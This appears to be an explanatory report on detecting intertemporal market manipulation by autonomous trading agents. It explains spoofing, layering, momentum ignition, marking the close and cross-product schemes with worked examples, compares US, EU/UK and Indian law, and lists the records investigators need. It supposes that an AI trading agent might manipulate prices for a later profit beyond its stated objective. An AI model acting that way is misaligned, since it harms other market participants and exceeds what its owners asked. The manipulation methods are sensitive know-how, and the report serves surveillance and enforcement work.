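# Detecting intertemporal manipulation by autonomous trading agents

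## How an early trade can set up a later profit

Intertemporal manipulation is a form of market abuse in which a trader moves a price with early orders or trades so that a later trade, or a position the trader already holds, makes more money. The early activity often earns nothing or loses money, and the profit follows sometimes within seconds and sometimes days later. Regulators and exchanges have pursued human traders for this in shares, futures and options for decades. Autonomous trading agents, which are programs that choose and send orders without a person approving each one, can produce the same sequence of orders, possibly without anyone asking for it. An investigator has to find that sequence among many ordinary orders and then show that the early part served the later one.

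### Orders, prices and derivatives

Most shares and futures trade on electronic exchanges, each of which keeps an order book: the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price or better. If nobody will trade at that price yet, the order waits in the book, and the trader can cancel it at any time before it fills. A market order has no price limit and trades at once against the best orders waiting on the other side. Take a futures contract with this book:

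| Price | Contracts buyers want | Contracts sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| 100.2 | | 50 |
| 100.1 | | 30 |
| 99.9 | 30 | |
| 99.8 | 50 | |

The best buyer bids 99.9 and the best seller asks 100.1, so the ordinary price is about 100. A market order to buy 60 contracts takes the 30 at 100.1 and then 30 of the 50 at 100.2, for an average of 100.15. The lowest ask is now 100.2, which raises the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask from 100 to 100.05. That rise is the order's price impact, the change in price that a trader's own orders or trades cause.

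An order can affect the price without trading. Other traders and their programs monitor the order book to predict where the price is going. When a large sell order appears, they may expect more supply to follow, so buyers lower their bids and sellers lower their offers to sell before the price falls. If the owner then cancels the large order, the owner has moved the price and paid little or nothing to do so. Cancelling is not suspicious in itself, since traders on modern exchanges cancel most of the orders they enter, usually because a related price has moved and the old order is out of date.

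Traders can also profit through derivatives, which are contracts whose payoff depends on the price of an "underlying" share, index or commodity. A cash-settled call option with a strike price of 100 pays max(*S* − 100, 0), where *S* is the underlying's price at settlement. It pays nothing if *S* is 99 and 2 if *S* is 102. A trader holding 10,000 of these calls gains 5,000 when *S* rises from 100 to 100.5, whether the rise came from news or from the trader's own buying.

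### The two legs

An intertemporal manipulation has three elements. The first leg is the set of early orders or trades that move the price. The price effect is that movement. The second leg is the later trade or settlement from which the trader profits. It need not involve an order, because an option that expires at a moved price pays out with no further action from its holder. The law adds further tests, especially of intent, that differ between jurisdictions.

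Suppose the contract in the table is trading at around 100, and the whole visible supply is 80 contracts. A trader places orders to sell 300 more, slightly above the best offer so that nobody fills them straight away. Other participants lower their prices, and when the price falls to 99, the trader buys 10 contracts and cancels the 300. With the apparent supply gone, the price drifts back. The trader then places orders to buy 300 contracts, waits for the price to reach 101, sells the 10 and cancels the buy orders.

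The gain is 10 × (101 − 99) = 20 points. An honest round trip at the prices in the table, buying at 100.1 and selling at 99.9, would have lost 2 points. The gain came from the other side of each small trade. Whoever sold at 99 received 10 points less than at the ordinary price, and whoever bought at 101 paid 10 points more.

No single trade in this sequence looks wrong. The trader bought 10 contracts at 99 and sold 10 at 101, each time at the market price. Anyone reviewing only completed trades would see a small, well-timed round trip. A reviewer can see the pattern only by putting one trader's orders, trades and cancellations in time order. They show a large order on one side, a small fill on the other and a cancellation, followed by the same steps with the sides reversed.

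The large orders carry a risk. If someone had bought all 300 contracts in the first half and the price had then risen by one point, the trader would have lost 300 points, fifteen times the whole gain. A trader who does not want those orders filled therefore has good reason to keep them away from the best price and cancel them quickly.

### Four forms

The example above is spoofing, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it fills, to mislead others about supply or demand. Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices, for example if the trader had split the 300 contracts into six orders of 50, each at a different price. In both, the first-leg orders never trade, and the trader profits in the same instrument on the opposite side of the book, usually within seconds or minutes.

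A trader can also push a price up with real purchases to draw in trend-followers, a practice often called momentum ignition. Suppose a trader buys 100 contracts at an average of 100.5, driving the price from 100 to 101. People and programs that buy in rising markets join in and push the price to 102. The trader sells to them at an average of 101.5 and makes 100 points. If no one follows, the trader's own selling drives the price back down, and the trader will probably lose money.

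Marking the close means trading near the end of a session to influence the closing or settlement price. The profit comes from a position the trader already holds. Funds and lenders use the closing price to calculate a holding's marked value, which is its value at the current market price before it is sold. If a fund owns a million shares and buys 20,000 more in the last minute, lifting the close by 0.50, it adds 500,000 to the marked value of its original holding. The fund could hardly sell a million shares at that price, but it or its manager still benefits if a management fee, a bonus or a loan limit depends on the marked value.

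In cross-product manipulation, the trader moves the price of one instrument to profit on another whose value depends on it. The holder of the 10,000 calls might overpay by 1,000 in total while buying the underlying, and collect 5,000 more on the options. The first leg loses money on its own, so a reviewer who can see only the underlying market will see just a bad trade. When an option settles against a closing price, a burst of buying in the final minutes can be both cross-product manipulation and marking the close.

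### Legitimate trading that looks similar

Market makers quote a bid and an offer at the same time and earn the gap between them, which is 0.2 per contract in the table. They cancel and replace quotes whenever the price moves. A market maker who has bought too much may also show far more on the sell side for a while to get rid of the surplus. So honest market making also produces lopsided displays, small fills and quick cancellations. Unlike a manipulator, an honest market maker is willing to trade on every quote, but order records are only indirect evidence of that willingness.

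Hedging can resemble the third and fourth forms. A bank that has sold call options to a client loses when the underlying rises, so it buys the underlying as protection, and buys more as the price climbs. Near expiry, that can mean heavy buying just before the close. The direction of the other position helps distinguish hedging from manipulation. If the bank's purchases push up the settlement price, the bank owes its client more, whereas the holder of the 10,000 calls would receive more from identical purchases.

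Large investors split their orders. A pension fund that wants 500,000 shares may buy them in hundreds of small pieces through the day, because a single market order would use up the best offers in the book and get a much worse price. This buying may push the share price up all afternoon, as in momentum ignition. But the rise costs the fund money, since each later piece is more expensive, and the fund keeps the shares instead of selling them to traders who bought as the price rose. The last purchases of the day also raise the marked value of the shares the fund bought in the morning, so an ordinary purchase programme can look like marking the close.

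### Who watches

Exchanges, brokers and regulators all monitor trading, but each sees different data. An exchange has every order and cancellation on its own market but generally can't see what the same trader does elsewhere. A broker knows the customer's identity and sees the orders placed through it, but not those placed through other brokers. Regulators can demand records from both and combine them, usually later and at greater expense.

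In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares and options on them, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees futures. FINRA, a self-regulatory body for brokers, also runs surveillance across several share and option markets. Markets are overseen by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in the United Kingdom, by national authorities in the European Union, and by the Securities and Exchange Board of India in India. British and EU rules require brokers and trading venues to report suspicious orders as well as suspicious trades, which matters for spoofing because its first leg contains no trades. Cross-product manipulation is difficult for all of these bodies to police, because the two legs can be on different exchanges and, in the United States, under different regulators.

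### What the agent is for, and how far ahead it reaches

When the trader is a program, an auditor has a written statement of what it is trying to do, which investigators of human traders rarely get. The agent's nominal objective is what its designers say it optimises and over what period, such as trading profit over the next five minutes. Its effective horizon is how far into the future consequences actually influence its choices, which can differ from the stated period. For example, an agent with that five-minute objective might repeatedly overpay for shares in the early afternoon, and its owner's options might then gain at the close. If those gains helped to shape the buying, the agent's effective horizon extends to the close.

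The gap matters because an auditor may use the nominal period to decide where to look for a second leg. An auditor who trusts the five-minute figure will search five minutes of records, find no profit, and attribute the purchases to poor execution. The figure could also be used to argue that an agent concerned only with the next five minutes cannot have been working towards the close. That defence is credible only if somebody has tested how the agent behaves. An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and suspect manipulation when a position gained at the close by coincidence. Even a horizon that really is short does not rule out manipulation, because the whole 300-contract sequence could fit inside a minute.

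### AI agents in the market in late 2026

Large financial firms use AI agents widely but seldom let them trade alone. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the FCA, received full responses from 105 firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those firms had deployed agents. Most used them to support human decisions, while 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% (about two firms) had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for tasks such as executing trades or planned to within the coming year. The respondents included banks and insurers as well as investment firms, so the figures don't describe trading desks specifically.

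JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed Financial Times coverage. St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that professional traders regard full autonomy as distant, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. The traders have an interest in protecting their jobs, but the firms' current policies support their view.

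Retail brokers have gone much further. At the end of September 2026, Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). A customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, which can include a standing order to run a strategy overnight. The agent trades from a separate account, and the customer can cap the size of its trades. Roberts says customers can opt into approving each trade, while the Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *睡着觉也能炒股？*, reports that approval is switched on by default. The discrepancy matters because an agent that needs approval for each trade is much less autonomous.

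More than 150,000 Robinhood customers had already opened agent accounts through a more technical tool that the company released in May. By late September, agents of various kinds were carrying out nearly 30 million operations a day on Robinhood's platform, though that figure probably includes much besides trades. Public, SoFi and Coinbase launched agent products between March and June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

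Officials have begun to ask what this means for market integrity. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, as saying that AI trading could bring "sophisticated forms of manipulation". In June 2026 seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about agentic trading, and Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* lists market integrity among their concerns. On 23 November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which sets out expectations for firms that build or deploy such products.

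Most retail accounts are too small to move the price of a heavily traded share, but they may be able to move the prices of thinly traded shares and options. Many agents acting on the same signal may also move prices together. According to Finder, Robinhood tells customers that it does not control, supervise or audit the outside agents they connect. It still receives every order those agents send it, so it can search its own records for both the early trade and the later, profitable one. If a customer connects one agent to accounts at two brokers, each broker may see only one of the two trades.

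## What has to be proved, and to what standard

An investigator who has found a large order, a small fill on the other side and a quick cancellation still has to show that the pattern amounts to an offence. Discussions of how hard this is often conflate three things: the mental state, which is what the trader must have intended, known or ignored; the standard of proof, which is how sure a judge, jury or panel must be; and the evidence from which they may draw their conclusion.

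To convict the trader who displayed 300 contracts in order to trade 10, a criminal jury in the United States would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the trader meant to cancel the 300 from the start. A regulator suing for a fine would only have to show that this was more likely than not, a standard that American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence and British lawyers call the balance of probabilities. The intention to be proved and the order records used as evidence would be the same in both cases. An EU regulator might not have to prove the intention at all.

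### Spoofing and the close in US futures

Section 4c(a)(5) of the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US statute on futures, contains three prohibitions that differ in the mental state they require. Paragraph (A) forbids buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid, whatever the trader intended. Paragraph (B) forbids "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading during the closing period. Paragraph (C) forbids spoofing. Congress added all three in 2010, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2013) explained in formal guidance how it interprets them.

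To prove spoofing, the investigator must show that the trader placed a bid or offer on a regulated venue intending to cancel it before it filled. Recklessness is not enough. The CFTC does not require a pattern, so a single order can break the law. It also does not require an intent to manipulate the price. The second leg, here the purchase of 10 contracts at 99, is not part of the offence. It helps to explain why the 300 were in the book, but the trader would still have spoofed without it.

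Industry groups objected that, unless the rule required manipulative intent, it would catch honest trading that looks the same as spoofing from outside. They gave the example of a trader who enters a larger order than necessary to be certain of completing a hedge, then cancels the remainder. The CFTC refused to add the requirement, but accepted that cancelling as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is not spoofing. It also refused to treat a partial fill as automatic proof of innocence. A market maker who plans to cancel only if the price moves still wants the trade if it doesn't, unlike a trader who plans to cancel regardless. This distinction also mattered in the appeal of Michael Coscia, the first trader convicted under the provision.

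Paragraph (B) is easier to satisfy and applies directly to marking the close. Recklessness means departing so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the trader was unaware of what was happening. The closing period is the period that sets the settlement price, and conduct shortly before it can count, such as building a large position to disrupt the close. A large effect on the settlement price does not establish a violation by itself. The CFTC also considers whether trading was orderly, for example whether successive prices were rationally related and whether the derivative's price stayed in line with the price of its underlying.

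### Price manipulation and the DRW judgment

The older offence of price manipulation demands much more. The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) adopted Rule 180.2, which keeps the four elements that earlier cases had developed:

- The accused had the ability to influence market prices.
- An artificial price existed, meaning one that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand.
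- The accused caused it.
- The accused specifically intended to create such a price.

Attempted manipulation requires only the intention to manipulate and some act towards carrying it out. The Air Transport Association, whose member airlines buy fuel, warned the CFTC that it was committing itself to a standard that had proven "remarkably difficult to enforce". By contrast, the exchange operator CME Group argued that letting the agency presume an artificial price from the trader's conduct would merge separate elements into one. The CFTC replied that some cases need economic analysis, but in others the artificial price follows from what the trader did.

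*CFTC v. Wilson and DRW*, which a federal judge in New York decided in 2018, tested that reply. Don Wilson's trading firm, DRW, held a large position in a thinly traded interest-rate swap future. Every day the clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, moved cash between the two sides according to a settlement price. It based that price on bids and trades in a 15-minute window, or on rates in the ordinary swap market if there were none. DRW thought its contract was worth more than an ordinary swap because it would receive cash when interest rates rose and could invest it at the higher rates, and would pay out cash when rates fell and it could borrow cheaply. It therefore repeatedly bid above the ordinary swap rate during the window. Nobody sold to it, but the bids raised the settlement price, so DRW received cash on the position it already held.

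The CFTC argued that this was manipulation because DRW had placed its bids in the window to raise the settlement price, so the price reflected DRW's wish for a payment and not legitimate demand.

Judge Richard Sullivan disagreed. Anyone could have accepted the bids, and DRW was willing to buy at those prices because it expected to profit. The CFTC had not shown that the settlement prices exceeded what the contract was worth. It had also argued in a circle, calling the price artificial because the trader had intended to affect it. The claim of attempted manipulation failed too, because intending to move a price is not the same as intending to make it artificial.

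To see why the value of the contract mattered so much, suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts that would otherwise settle at 100, believes they are worth 105, and bids 102 in the window. The bid raises the day's settlement on those contracts by 20,000. But if somebody sells at 102, the trader also expects to make 3 on each contract bought, so the bid makes sense even without the existing position. By contrast, the call holder's overpriced purchases in the earlier example made sense only because of the options. To prove price manipulation after DRW, an investigator needs an estimate of the price without the suspect's orders and some test of whether those orders were worth placing on their own.

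Goelman (2019), who ran the CFTC's enforcement division when the case went to trial, stressed in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove* that Wilson had admitted trying to move the price and had succeeded. The judgment does not bind other courts, but the difficulty is general. Beville and Rahill (2025), in *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud*, wrote that prosecutors struggle most when a price effect is brief or mixed up with other trading, and when the accused made no false statement. Both conditions are common in intertemporal manipulation.

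### Fraud without an artificial price

The CFTC can avoid this problem by using Rule 180.1, which it adopted alongside Rule 180.2. Rule 180.1 forbids manipulative devices and schemes to defraud in connection with futures, swaps (contracts whose payments depend on changing prices or rates) and sales of commodities. The CFTC must show that the accused acted intentionally or recklessly, rather than negligently or by honest mistake, but it need not show that an artificial price existed or that anyone intended to create one.

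Several industry groups wanted the CFTC to require specific intent here as well, and it refused. The law firm Clifford Chance has argued that this was a mistake, because the securities cases the agency relied on for recklessness involved deception and do not justify the same test for ordinary trading on an open market. Senator Carl Levin had asked for a rule requiring traders to prove that their conduct was not manipulative. The CFTC instead left the burden of proof with whoever brings the case, who must meet it by a preponderance of the evidence.

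One desk at a firm may buy the shares while another holds the options, and neither may know enough to be at fault alone. US courts disagree on whether a plaintiff can prove a company's state of mind by combining what different employees did and knew. The CFTC declined to rule this method out and said it would follow the law of each federal circuit.

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Phillips* (2025) shows how broadly fraud liability can apply, even under the criminal standard. Neil Phillips, a British hedge fund manager, had paid about $2 million for an option that would pay his fund $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand at any time before the option expired. Early on 26 December 2017, with most markets closed, Phillips had a banker sell $725 million for rand in less than an hour. When the rate reached 12.499, he told the banker to stop.

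Those trades were real, unlike a spoofer's orders. Phillips argued on appeal that the judge should have told the jury it had to find an artificial exchange rate, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the judge did not err by omitting that instruction. Prosecutors had charged a fraud on the party that owed the $20 million, so the central issue was intent to deceive. Phillips had told the banker in writing that the "aim" was to trade through 12.50, which left much less to infer than order records would have. The CFTC had no direct authority over the currency trades, but the option, the second leg, counted as a swap and so brought the case within the statute. *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court refused Phillips's application without comment in June 2026. The conviction therefore stands, but such a refusal does not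 endorse the lower court's reasoning.

### US shares and exchange rules

US share markets have no separate spoofing statute, as the consultancy Patomak notes in *Spoofing Enforcement Cases and Steps to Protect Your Firm*. Regulators rely on more general provisions of the Securities Exchange Act. Section 9(a)(2) forbids a series of transactions that creates active trading, or raises or depresses a price, if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. (The Commodity Exchange Act has its own section 9(a)(2), which makes futures manipulation a crime.) This purpose requirement suits momentum ignition, where the trader needs others to follow, better than it suits a fund that pushes up the closing price to raise the reported value of its holdings, since the fund gains even if nobody follows.

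Rule 10b-5 is broader. It forbids schemes to defraud, misleading statements, and practices that operate as a fraud in connection with buying or selling a security. Most US courts accept recklessness under Rule 10b-5 in civil cases. Rule 180.1 copies its structure.

King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement* lists these provisions together with FINRA's Rules 2020 and 5210, and states that every spoofing case requires proof of an intention to cancel. This claim is too broad for Rule 5210. The rule's supplementary material describes a frequent pattern in which a party enters several limit orders on one side, supply and demand change, and the party trades on the other side and then cancels the first orders. The description includes no state of mind. FINRA can discipline a broker for this pattern, but the rule applies only to member firms and their staff.

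Futures exchanges enforce their own rules, which bind participants by contract. CME's Rule 575 requires traders to place orders only to execute genuine transactions, and it forbids placing an order with the intent to cancel it before execution. It also forbids sending messages with intent to mislead others and acting with reckless disregard for the orderly conduct of trading. A CME panel decides on a preponderance of the evidence and can fine or suspend a trader, but cannot imprison one.

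When intent is required but there is no written evidence of it, all these bodies allow it to be inferred from behaviour. Under CME's guidance on Rule 575, investigators consider the size of an order relative to the market, how long it was open to a fill, and whether the trader could have managed the risk if it had filled. In a case the CFTC settled in September 2025, about 88% of the trader's genuine orders received fills, compared with only about 2% of the contracts in the suspected spoof orders, according to Patomak. Such figures are evidence of intent, but they do not lower the legal requirement to prove it, and a market maker with a similar gap could still offer an innocent explanation.

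### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The test for manipulation in the EU's Market Abuse Regulation starts with the effect of the conduct. The UK kept its own version of the regulation after Brexit. Article 15 bans market manipulation and attempts at it. Article 12(1)(a) defines manipulation to include any transaction, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also covers behaviour that secures, or is likely to secure, a price at an abnormal or artificial level.

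Neither limb mentions intent. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal held, against the broker Winterflood, that similar language in the UK's earlier law did not require the regulator to prove a purpose of distorting the market. Under Article 12(1)(a), a trader can avoid liability by establishing both that the reasons for the conduct were legitimate and that it conformed to a market practice the regulator has formally accepted, but few such practices exist. This puts part of the burden of proof on the trader, as Senator Levin had wanted in the United States.

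The other limbs of Article 12(1) set different tests. Article 12(1)(b) covers behaviour that affects or is likely to affect a price and uses a fictitious device or other deception. The limbs on spreading false information and on false benchmark submissions require that the person knew or ought to have known that the information was false. Article 12(2) gives specific examples of manipulation. One is trading at the open or close that is likely to mislead investors who rely on the displayed prices. Another is placing or cancelling orders, including by algorithm, in ways that create a false signal or make genuine orders harder to identify.

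Annex I to the Regulation lists indicators for investigators to consider. Several match the forms of manipulation described earlier:

- orders that change the visible order book and disappear before they execute;
- positions that reverse within a short period;
- concentrated trading followed by a price change that later reverses;
- trading around the time when a reference or settlement price is calculated.

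An indicator is not proof, and the Regulation states this expressly. A pension fund's last purchases of the day could satisfy the fourth.

Intent still matters in Europe, especially for penalties and in criminal cases. In July 2025 the UK's Upper Tribunal upheld the FCA's fines and bans against three traders for spoofing Italian government bond futures. Patomak reports that the tribunal called their strategy "dishonest". A finding of dishonesty supports an industry ban in a way that a misleading signal alone might not. UK regulatory cases use the balance of probabilities, while the Regulation leaves the standard in EU countries to national law. EU criminal law on market manipulation requires intention and is aimed at serious cases. British prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt.

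### India

India's rules use the language of fraud but set a lower requirement for state of mind. Regulation 3 of SEBI's Prohibition of Fraudulent and Unfair Trade Practices (PFUTP) Regulations forbids fraudulent dealing in securities and manipulative or deceptive devices. Regulation 4 forbids manipulative and unfair practices and lists examples, including creating a false or misleading appearance of trading and manipulating a reference price. The regulations define fraud to include conduct that induces others to deal "whether in a deceitful manner or not".

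In a 2017 case against Kanaiyalal Patel, India's Supreme Court held that a guilty mind is not essential under regulations 3 and 4, and that the standard of proof is the preponderance of probabilities. In 2016 it had allowed SEBI to infer manipulation from surrounding facts such as the volume, timing and persistence of trades. Some paragraphs still refer to intent, including regulation 4(2)(b), which concerns dealing intended only as a device to move a price, with no real transfer of ownership. *SEBI's Interim Order Against Jane Street* (Kochar, 2025) lists that paragraph among the provisions SEBI cited against the US trading firm, so SEBI did not rely only on rules that do not require intent.

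### The regimes compared

The standards in the table apply to civil, regulatory or disciplinary cases. Criminal cases in all these countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt or its local equivalent, and usually a more demanding mental state.

| Provision | Mental state | Effect on price | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| US futures: spoofing, section 4c(a)(5)(C) | Intent to cancel before execution | Not required | Preponderance |
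| US futures: disorderly close, section 4c(a)(5)(B) | Intent or recklessness | Not enough alone | Preponderance |
| US futures: price manipulation, Rule 180.2 | Specific intent to create an artificial price | Artificial price required, except for attempts | Preponderance |
| US futures and swaps: fraud, Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness | Not required | Preponderance |
| US securities: section 9(a)(2) | Purpose of inducing others to trade | Price movement or active trading | Preponderance |
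| US securities: Rule 10b-5 | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Not a separate element in SEC cases | Preponderance |
| CME Rule 575, cancelled orders | Intent to cancel before execution | Not required | Preponderance |
| EU and UK: Article 12(1)(a) | None stated | Misleading signal or abnormal price, actual or likely | Balance of probabilities in the UK; national law in the EU |
| India: PFUTP regulations 3 and 4 | Not always required | Depends on the paragraph | Preponderance of probabilities |

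Authorities can act before they reach any of these standards. SEBI's restrictions on Jane Street rested on a prima facie case, meaning one that appears sound before the other side has answered it in full. Under Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation, a broker's duty to report begins at reasonable suspicion. A broker who sees the call holder overpay for the underlying just before expiry has to report it, even if the options are at another firm and nobody has established why the customer was buying.

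## Which records the investigator needs

A broker's report of suspicious trading usually covers one customer at one firm. To find out whether the call holder made the expensive purchases to benefit the options position, an investigator has to collect records from several other places. The order of the requests matters because the investigator needs the earlier records to know what to ask for next.

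### The requests, in order

The investigator first needs every timestamped message the exchange holds about the account's orders, covering entry, changes to price or size, fills and cancellation. The investigator can then work out how long each order stayed open, how much of it filled, and whether the trader cancelled the 300 contracts before or after buying the 10.

The investigator also needs the order book as it stood at any moment, which can be rebuilt by replaying all participants' messages in sequence. The rebuilt book shows whether an order was large relative to the market, since 300 contracts is unremarkable in a book of 20,000 but enormous in a book of 80. It also shows how far the order was from the best price, how many orders were ahead of it, and how other traders reacted.

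The third request is for the name of the account's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately keeps the profit. If one person buys shares through one broker and holds options at another, the two positions look like they belong to unrelated people until somebody connects the accounts.

The fourth set of records covers positions in related instruments and on other venues, and the investigator needs the holdings as well as the trades. Some second legs don't appear in any trading database. For example, if a fund manager marked the close to earn a bonus, the evidence of the gain is in an employment contract.

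The investigator collects messages and source code last, because they usually take longest to obtain and the order data narrow down which people and dates to ask about. The investigator should still demand on the first day that they be preserved, before anyone deletes a chat. They are often the best evidence of purpose, as Phillips's message to the banker was. Code can be just as direct if it contains a rule to cancel any order that is close to being filled.

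### The US Consolidated Audit Trail

For US shares and listed options, most of the records in the first three requests are in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how it works. Brokers and exchanges report each time an order is created, routed, changed, executed or cancelled. An order may pass through two brokers before it reaches an exchange, with a different number at each stage. The CAT's operator links those numbers under a single identifier. An older system, the electronic "blue sheets", covers only executed trades, so it misses the first leg of a spoofing scheme.

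The CAT is a tool for reconstructing a scheme, not for stopping one in progress. Firms report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade, regulators get raw data a day later, and the corrected and linked version can take until the sixth day.

The Consolidated Audit Trail no longer contains customers' names. In January 2026, after long-running privacy objections, the SEC ended the requirement to collect names, addresses and years of birth. Each customer still has a coded ID that is meant to be the same at every broker, so a regulator can see that one customer bought shares at one firm and options at another. To learn who the customer is, the regulator looks up the account identifiers attached to that ID and then writes to each broker. The blue sheets include names but neither the coded IDs nor these account identifiers, so matching records between the two systems is awkward.

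The method is weakest for foreign customers. Someone who shows a passport to one broker and a different government ID to another may receive two codes, and the SEC acknowledges that this makes it harder to see all of that person's trading.

Records of older trades may also be missing. The SEC now allows CAT data to be deleted after three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months. After six months, an investigator may therefore be unable to rebuild an options book from the CAT alone. These periods are short because of the volume of data. The median daily count of options quotes rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion by March 2025. Until 2028, some brokers also do not have to link a customer's order to the larger order in which they bundled it.

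The CAT does not cover futures or swaps, which is its most serious gap for cross-product cases. If a trader pushes up share prices to profit on an index future, the CAT contains only the losing share trades.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking control of the CAT from the exchanges and FINRA, and paying for it with money from Congress. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that firms would send substantially the same data directly to the SEC or its designee. Most of these gaps would therefore remain. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), and the SEC has given no date for a final rule.

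### Operator identifiers on futures exchanges

Futures exchanges keep their own records. CME Group (2019) requires each order message to include the operator's user ID, an account number, the price, quantity and product, and a flag showing whether the order was entered manually or automatically. ICE Futures U.S. uses the same flag, according to its *IFUS Tag 1028 FAQ*.

Firms that connect to CME must also keep their own audit trail. CME Group's *iLink 3* specification calls for it to include messages in both directions, with an identifier linking all those that belong to one order. The exchange's file shows when the 10 contracts were filled, but only the firm's file shows when the trader's system received notice of the fill. If the firm sent the cancellation of the 300 before that notice arrived, the fill cannot have triggered the cancellation.

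The operator ID is less useful when software does the trading. According to Waitz, a regulatory affairs director at the surveillance vendor Eventus, a team ID for an automated system identifies the group that manages it rather than the program itself. A team that runs several strategies may send all their orders under one ID, so the investigator has to separate the strategies by other means.

### Order records, clocks and algorithm labels in Europe

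The EU goes further under MiFID II, its main law on trading, and the UK inherited the framework when it left. Trading venues must keep details of every order for at least five years, including changes, cancellations and rejections. Each record has codes for the client and, where applicable, for the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision and the one that handled execution. But Europe has no equivalent of the CAT. Regulators receive daily reports of executed trades, but they have to request order records from each venue and merge the files.

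Merging files works only if the clocks agree. EU rules allow clocks to differ from standard time by at most 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading, one millisecond for most other electronic trading, and one second for voice trading. Legis1 reports that the SEC's proposal would allow most firms 50 milliseconds, and one second for clocks that record only manual order events and allocations.

Suppose a trader buys through one broker and, 60 milliseconds later, cancels an opposing order through another. If the first broker's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and the second's is 50 milliseconds slow, the merged file puts the cancellation 40 milliseconds before the purchase. If both clocks were accurate to within 100 microseconds, the file would misstate the interval by at most 0.2 milliseconds. The problem mostly disappears within a single exchange, because the exchange processes messages in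 a definite sequence.

The European algorithm label must be unique to a set of code or a trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently, so an investigator can retrieve every order one algorithm sent, across all the instruments it traded. The label has two weaknesses for AI agents. It covers algorithms inside the investment firm, so when a retail customer's own agent decides to buy, the record may identify only the customer. A firm could also change a language model's behaviour by rewriting its instructions, without changing the code. Whether the firm would then assign a new label depends on how it interprets "strategy".

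### One scheme, seen three ways

Suppose the holder of the 10,000 calls bought them on Monday through broker B. The options have a strike of 100 and settle in cash at Friday's closing price. Five minutes before Friday's close, the share price is 100. In those last five minutes, the holder buys 4,000 shares through broker A at an average price of 100.25. The holder also displays six buy orders of 5,000 shares each, just below the best bid, and cancels them all. The share closes at 100.50 and opens the next Monday at 100, and the holder sells the shares at that price.

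| Event | Trades in the share | One venue's full order data | Orders and positions across venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of 4,000 shares at 100.25 | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Rise to 100.50 and return to 100 | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Six buy orders, all cancelled | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| 10,000 calls at broker B | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| Result the investigator calculates | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 1,000 | Gain of 4,000 |

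In trade data alone, this pattern looks like a customer who bought late, paid too much, then changed its mind and sold. A pension fund finishing a purchase programme could produce similar data, at least until the sale.

The order data make the episode more puzzling, because this customer was buying and the displayed demand only raised the customer's own costs. An investigator limited to one venue's records might reasonably attribute the episode to a badly designed execution program.

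The options gave the customer a motive, because the rise added 5,000 to their payout. If the same records instead showed that the customer had *sold* the calls, hedging would be a likelier explanation than manipulation.

Even position reports can miss a position. The SEC describes a large options position report that gives each account's holdings at the start and end of the day. If the holder had bought the calls at 3.50 p.m. on the Friday and let them expire at the close, they might not appear in either snapshot, and the investigator would also need records of the options trades.

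### Additional records for an AI agent

All of this applies to an AI agent too, since its orders pass through the same brokers and exchanges. But the fifth request has to cover much more than source code, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its model, its instructions and whatever it has stored from earlier sessions.

| Record | What to collect | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and settings in use that day | Whether a later test uses the model that traded |
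| Instructions | Standing prompts, user requests and every edit, with times | Whether anyone mentioned the close or the options |
| Memory | A copy from before each decision | What the agent had stored about the later profit |
| Reward or scoring code | The code, its inputs and the period it scored | Whether gains beyond the nominal period counted |
| Retraining dates | Each date, the data used and the version chosen | Whether behaviour changed after an update |
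| Tool calls | Each request to a data source or broker, with the reply | What the agent looked up before trading |
| Rejected orders | Orders that the firm, broker or exchange refused | What the agent tried to do |

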